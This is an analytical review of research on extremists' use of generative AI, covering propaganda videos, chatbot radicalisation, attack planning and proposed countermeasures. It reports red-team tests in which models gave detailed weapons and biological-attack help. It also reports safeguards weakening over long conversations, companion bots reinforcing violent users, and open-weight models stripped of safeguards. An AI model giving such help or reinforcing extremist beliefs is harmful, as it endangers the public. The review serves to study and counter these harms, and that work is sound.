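In the GNET paper *An ‘Ode to Violence’*, Lucini (2026) described AI videos that celebrated killers with hardly any ideological message. Lucini followed three online communities: the extreme right, jihadist supporters and the True Crime Community, a subculture whose members idolise murderers. All three used Viggle AI, an app that animates still pictures, to show attackers dancing, often at the scene of the attack with the number of dead on screen. In the comments, some viewers asked for more information about an attack or for a video of another killer. Lucini gave many examples but no total for the videos or accounts.

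Pugnana (2026), in *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot*, described TikTok videos in which cartoon carrots and potatoes torture and kill each other. A few of the videos imitate extremist propaganda. In one, which carries hashtags used by Islamic State supporters, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that the Carrot State will rise again. Pugnana accepted that committed supporters had not made these videos but feared that the videos would make cruelty seem normal and lead some young viewers towards real extremist propaganda. After news headlines had presented this harm as established, The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* pointed out that the researchers had not studied a sample of children and had no control group.

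GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026) is about videos that Islamic State supporters make in CapCut, an editing app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The videos show well-known jihadist figures or symbols but carry no media outlet's logo. The study is mainly about editing. CapCut offers filters, effects and transitions, and using it does not make a video AI-generated. ISD found a clearer link to AI. Supporters were using CapCut filters to turn official propaganda into anime, and one account posted 25 such versions between June and August 2026, with about 137,000 views in total.

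ISD's study also includes figures that the Insights lack. Over six months, its researchers found 150 AI-made jihadist videos on TikTok from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. Some of the makers supported Islamic State or al-Qaeda, some belonged to a fandom that celebrates killers of Christians, and others only wanted to provoke people. Six days before ISD published, 42 of the accounts were still active, but all 71 were gone by the day of publication.

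A small group of researchers at ITSTIME, an Italian team that studies terrorism, wrote all three of these 2026 GNET Insights on the videos and the earlier ones on the Rocket.Chat newsreader and AI translation. ISD also cites their work, though it collected its own videos.

### Was adoption slow?

In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (September 2025), David Wells, a former head of research at a United Nations counter-terrorism body, argued that terrorists had adopted generative AI slowly and experimentally. He saw little evidence of a surge in propaganda, better targeting or a stronger effect on audiences. In his view, groups had tried new uses once and not developed them further. His main example was the AI news anchor, which got a lot of attention in 2024 but never became a routine format.

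He also cited a finding that AI content made up around 2% of posts on X by UK far-right groups and figures between January and May 2025. Sibley and Bowes's *Exploiting the Algorithm*, the source of that finding, examined seven such groups and individuals. Its table lists 62 AI or probable AI posts out of 4,664, about 1.3%, and no account was much above 2%. The periods differ between accounts, and the study may have missed some AI content because much of it is unlabelled. AI's share of images and videos could also have been a good deal higher, since many posts presumably contained neither. This is still the best figure available because it compares AI posts with everything else the same accounts published.

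Wells compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had used AI to make fraud more convincing, produce child sexual abuse material and commit cybercrime without needing as much skill. He used the comparison to test possible reasons why terrorists had been slower to adopt AI. Lack of money or skill seemed unlikely, since many tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation could hardly explain it, since so much ordinary propaganda got through. Al-Qaeda's old, hierarchical leadership might hold it back, but long-established criminal groups had adapted.

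That left ideology, which restrains criminals much less, and the possibility that AI offered terrorists too little. A fraudster can make money directly by imitating a voice, while a propagandist who can already film, edit and post gains less from an AI newsreader. Wells suggested that many groups found their existing methods good enough, especially in the regions where terrorism is worst.

The 2026 evidence weakens part of this argument. AI videos now follow recognisable formats that several communities copy from one another, so "experimental" no longer describes young supporters on TikTok very well. But ISD found that the established pro-Islamic State outlets had mostly kept their old look, which fits Wells's view of organisations. He had also predicted that extremists' use of AI would grow along with everyone else's, and warned against mistaking this for innovation. The makers of the dancing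 killer videos, for example, used an app and a dance trend that were already popular.

None of the 2026 Insights gives AI's share of all extremist posts, so they cannot show that Wells's 2% is out of date. Researchers who search for AI videos will find them and tend to write about the strangest, such as the carrot caliph, so their examples don't show how common these videos are.

View counts do not show whether a video changed anyone's mind. TikTok plays one video after another, and its count includes people who were amused, disgusted or already in agreement. Comments are a poor guide too. One of the Hitler speeches on YouTube had 1.2 million views and about 16,000 comments, roughly one for every 75 views, and people who admire Hitler had more reason than most to comment. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the opinions of similar people who had and had not seen a video.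 They would also need a group who saw the same message without AI, such as a Hitler speech in German with subtitles, to measure what AI added. None of these studies made either comparison.

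## Since 2025: chatbots, attack planning and proposed countermeasures

In 2025 GNET's contributors paid more attention to private conversations with chatbots, which might confirm a user's grievance or help someone plan an attack. Unlike a propaganda video, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot bases each reply on what the user has already typed.

### Chatbots and radicalisation

At GNET's conference in May 2026, Kye Allen, a researcher on far-right extremism, described four ways in which conversations with AI had contributed to radicalisation or could reasonably be expected to. GNET's conference summary does not list them, but Allen had published two Insights on the subject in December 2025. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) is mainly about bots that extremists might build to recruit people, and *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) is mainly about ordinary chatbots.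 Together they cover four kinds of conversation, which may not be the four that Allen described at the conference.

| Kind of conversation | Evidence by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| With a bot that extremists built to recruit | Predicted, with scant evidence that any existed |
| With a bot that plays a killer or an extremist | Observed, with thousands of users but no general link to violence |
| With an ordinary chatbot that confirms a vulnerable user's beliefs | One confirmed political case and one before the French courts |
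| With a chatbot that helps to plan an attack | Several cases in 2025 |

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, had warned of the "terrorist chatbot" in July 2025. On Character.AI he talked to a bot presented as a senior Islamic State commander, which tried to recruit him. Allen tried one modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, and it recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start. But users of Character.AI create the characters themselves, often as a joke, and there was no evidence that committed extremists had made either bot. Allen also pointed out that until a recruiting bot can approach people itself, a potential recruit has to find it and keep talking to it.

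Allen thought ordinary chatbots were the more likely problem in the near term, though still a very rare one. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after weeks of conversation with a companion bot on the app Replika. He believed he was a *Star Wars* assassin and that he and the bot would be reunited after death. Allen called this the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped radicalise someone towards political violence. A 17-year-old in France, accused of using ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack, also claims it partly radicalised him. A defendant has an obvious reason to blame the software, and Chail had mental health problems, so neither case shows how much the chatbot contributed.

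Allen contrasts chatbots with films. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, was obsessed with *Taxi Driver*, but the film could not answer him. A chatbot can agree with a delusion, and one with a memory can bring it up again days later. Allen cites a study suggesting that such agreement may make users more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident.

ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested how general-purpose chatbots and companion apps reply to extreme views, using prompts on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants that represented successive phases of radicalisation. According to *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, the mainstream models' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and their safeguards did not reliably strengthen as the imaginary user came closer to doing harm. Claude was the only model that consistently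 calmed the conversation.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports a similar experiment on one companion app, Ourdream AI, with seven ideological profiles and three types of companion. In 28% of the interactions, the simulated user progressed to explicit violence without being actively discouraged. Companions with dominant personalities posed the greatest risk. The app de-escalated conversations most often with far-right and incel profiles. It gave the strongest reinforcement to accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse, and to Islamists.

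Both studies are good evidence of weak safeguards in the products they tested, and Claude's result suggests that developers can do better. But because the users were invented, the studies cannot show that a real person would have become more extreme, or that Claude would have talked anyone out of a belief.

Developers also cannot improve a model they no longer control. In the conference talk, Allen warned about the spread of open-weight models that people have stripped of their safeguards. Someone who runs such a model at home has no account for a company to suspend, and nobody else sees the conversation.

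### The attacks of 2025

There is more evidence that people have used AI to plan attacks. In January 2025 a man died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas that he had planned partly with generative AI. In May a 16-year-old carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using AI to prepare and to draft his manifesto. In June a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York claimed he had "used AI" to help make it.

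Wells reviewed these three cases in September 2025 while arguing that terrorists had been slow to adopt AI. He found no sign that AI had given the attackers anything they would have struggled to get elsewhere. This seems right on the public evidence, which in the New York case is only the suspect's own statement. But even when the information is available elsewhere, a chatbot may save days of searching or explain a step that would have made someone give up. Investigators would need the full conversations and the attackers' other searches to know whether this happened.

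Wells also thought it was unclear whether at least two of the three cases were terrorism, which usually requires a political, religious or ideological aim, but he did not say which two. Allen was less cautious and put the Las Vegas case and the Finnish stabbing on a list of cases in which extremists had consulted AI. His list also included a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs.

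### New claims about capability in 2026

In June 2026, Neves argued in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that extremists were acquiring AI skills from cybercriminals. Some people belong to both groups, particularly in the Com, a loose online network of hackers, extortionists and people devoted to violence. Neves works for Moonshot, a company that monitors extremism. Its researchers found AI tools for sale in the Com's violent channels, including one for exposing people's personal details, which buyers could use without knowing how to build it.

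The advertisements show that sellers expected to find customers there, but not that the tools worked or that many people bought them. Neves acknowledged that extremists remained well behind cybercriminals. In his most striking example, a small group of relatively unskilled hackers with no extremist motive used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records.

A month later, *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) considered lone attackers. Klempner works for Alice, an AI safety company. In February 2026, its researchers posed as lone attackers and asked several leading models about explosives and biological weapons. Specialists with doctorates checked the answers and counted as failures those that were both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with every stage of a biological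 attack.

Klempner gives examples but no failure rate. The testers were professionals, nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and the tests had no comparison group using only a search engine. The tests show that some safeguards failed in February 2026, but not how far a real novice would have got.

Klempner argues that this matters because effort deters attackers. He claims that each time the effort required for a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. If so, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort. A chatbot that halved the effort would leave twice as many people still trying, while one that cut it by a tenth would leave about 11% more. Alice's tests did not measure how much chatbots reduce the effort or check Klempner's rule.

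Klempner uses the same reasoning to play down the risk from open-weight models, arguing that they lag behind the best closed models and that removing their safeguards takes work. But open-weight models keep improving, and one person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model for others to download.

In August, *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discussed a *New York Times* report about biosecurity experts who had tested public chatbots and received strikingly detailed suggestions about obtaining and using dangerous pathogens. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a novice would probably have learned less from the same chatbots.

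The risk seems to have grown since 2025. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its newest models. The five biological cases in the report involved working scientists, whom Anthropic did not accuse of intending harm. Audrey Kurth Cronin, the keynote speaker at GNET's 2026 conference, said in May that AI advice on biological weapons had not yet spread to terrorist movements.

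### The weapons cell in Yemen

*AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (November 2026), a GNET Insight by Akash Shah, describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance and control software for missiles. Shah calls this the first publicly recorded case of a non-state armed group using an off-the-shelf AI tool in place of trained engineers on this scale.

The case comes from Anthropic's September report, which supports the central point. The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with one instance writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but not all. By the time the company banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

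Shah's article is less cautious than Anthropic's report in some respects. Its title attributes the work to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Anthropic never uses the name, as Shalev (2026) notes in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*. The location makes a Houthi connection likely but does not prove it. Shah also stresses that one rocket reached a test firing. Anthropic says the test appears to have failed, because the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The company has no evidence of a working weapon, and the range of more than 2,000 kilometres that Shah mentions was only a goal.

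The phrase "expertise barrier" in Shah's title also needs qualifying. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and Claude supplied the software skills they lacked. Nobody outside the company has published the conversations, so Shah had to rely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic is itself a GIFCT member.

The Yemen case weakens the 2025 view that AI added little, at least for organised armed groups. Engineers willing to write missile software in Yemen must be hard to find, and Claude did some of their work. On 2 December 2026, Juelich reported in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had integrated AI into combat and daily operations. Wells had found no such routine use 15 months earlier. For lone attackers, the 2026 evidence comes mainly from tests of what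 chatbots will provide. None of these Insights identifies an attack that would have failed without AI.

### What GNET's authors ask of AI companies

Klempner wants developers to test long conversations as well as single questions, and to judge where a whole conversation is heading. Alice's tests and ISD's rising risk scores both support this. However, the approach requires companies to analyse more of what their users write, and novelists and students also ask alarming questions.

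Klempner would also reserve advanced scientific help for people who have verified their identity. This might deter an attacker, but it would exclude legitimate users who need anonymity or lack accepted documents. Anthropic has instead restricted many biological questions in Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. It has also introduced new filters for explosives and weapons development. There is no sign that either step came from GNET's advice.

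Other GNET contributors have called for larger safety teams and for joint testing with social media firms. Joint testing makes sense because people often make propaganda with one company's tool and post it on another's platform. The companies could use invented examples instead of private data. Anthropic already shares findings with other developers after it discovers misuse, but joint testing would take place before a product's release.

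In an August 2026 Insight for GNET, Nathan Heath called for terrorism expertise in the frameworks that developers and governments use to manage the risks of the most advanced models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that developers and government AI institutes already treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. They may lack knowledge of which groups would attempt such an attack and how. Specialists could supply much of this knowledge without reading users' conversations.

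Neves asks AI companies to report on criminal and extremist misuse together, since the same people may be involved in both. Even Anthropic's unusually detailed September 2026 report does not include terrorism or violent extremism among the seven areas of harm it covers, which range from scams to biological misuse.

### Platforms and governments

GNET contributors advise platforms to employ open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material, and to share warning signs with one another. The supporter who posted altered Islamic State images on Instagram and clear ones elsewhere is good evidence for this advice. Companies already share hashes through GIFCT, but sharing a suspicion about a person is more intrusive than sharing the fingerprint of a known video, and a mistake could follow that person from one service to the next.

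Neither measure covers private conversations with a chatbot. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, warned in July that the usual monitoring may miss radicalisation in such conversations. The developer can often see them, but routine searches for extremist opinions would seriously intrude on people's privacy.

Governments get three main requests: regulation, public education and better access to data for researchers.

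ISD wants to close gaps in the law on conversational AI. Hall has suggested a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up racial, religious or sexual hatred, and Allen urged policymakers to consider his advice. The evidence for such an offence was thin in December 2025, when recruiting bots were still largely hypothetical. The offence could also catch satire, because it is often unclear whether the maker of an extremist character is serious. Legal pressure has worked on Character.AI, which removed Disney characters after Disney threatened action over copyright, while bots based on real extremists stayed up.

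Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) also called in October for stronger regulation that better reflects how people use AI in practice, in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*. VOX-Pol published the article, but Czerwinsky has also written for GNET, so the support is not fully independent.

Public education poses little risk to privacy or free expression, but none of the chatbot studies tested whether it works. The case for giving researchers access to data is stronger, because without it they cannot measure how common AI material is. At the 2026 conference, Alistair Pullar of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, proposed an independent body to vet researchers and control their access to sensitive data. Such a body would reduce the privacy risk, but in May it was still a proposal. GNET's host already gives vetted professionals access to a collection of far-right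 documents, which is useful but does not include platforms' data.

### AI in prevention work

AI companies might also offer help to users who seem to be turning to extremism. According to Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected*, the New Zealand company ThroughLine is exploring a service that would connect these users with human counsellors and a specialised chatbot. ThroughLine already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to direct people to support for problems such as self-harm and domestic violence.

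False alarms are the main difficulty, as with moderation classifiers. In his Insight for GNET on chatbots in prevention, Blasiak adds that people's behaviour offers few clues and that most models assess a single post, not its author. An angry question about immigration or a religious question about jihad is weak evidence that someone is dangerous. A system that treats such questions as signs of danger could discriminate against whole communities and make people afraid to ask them.

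A mistaken offer of counselling does much less harm than a mistaken report to the police. Such a service would be easier to justify if users could refuse it and the company kept the conversation confidential. But the company would still have to decide how to handle an explicit threat, and it should tell users its policy before they start talking. Blasiak's evidence comes from early observations in an ongoing research programme, so it is too soon to say whether these chatbots change anyone's beliefs.

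### GNET's influence on GIFCT's advice

*Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from April 2025, gives some idea of GNET's influence. Saltman and Gilmour (2025) wrote it for GIFCT and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation associated with the Christian Democrats. Both are senior GIFCT staff, though the brief gives their own views. They say they drew on GNET's work, conversations with companies, and a meeting of 40 researchers, practitioners and officials. Their reading list includes more than 20 GNET Insights.

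GNET's influence is clearest in the brief's description of the threat, which cites Insights on AI newsreaders, white supremacists' images, extremist music and 3D-printed guns. The brief changes at least one finding. It cites Borgonovo's Insight for the claim that better AI images now appear in "official ISIS-affiliated publications", but that Insight was about one supporter's news bulletins. The brief also mentions the Las Vegas explosion in connection with the fear that terrorists might use self-driving cars, rather than the bomber's use of AI in planning.

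The recommendations are much milder than those in GNET's Insights. Saltman and Gilmour encourage companies to share safety methods and develop a common way of classifying misuse, which would particularly help smaller developers. They advise governments to consult experts and prepare guidance on complying with regulation. They don't ask companies for larger safety teams or governments for better access to data. They classed only two of the 13 AI governance frameworks they reviewed, from China and the European Union, as regulatory. GNET is GIFCT's own academic arm, so even this influence is little evidence that outside companies or governments take its advice.

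Saltman and Gilmour recommended research that would help settle the argument about capability by comparing what violent groups do using AI with similar activity carried out without it. Alice tested the leading models ten months later but did not make this comparison.
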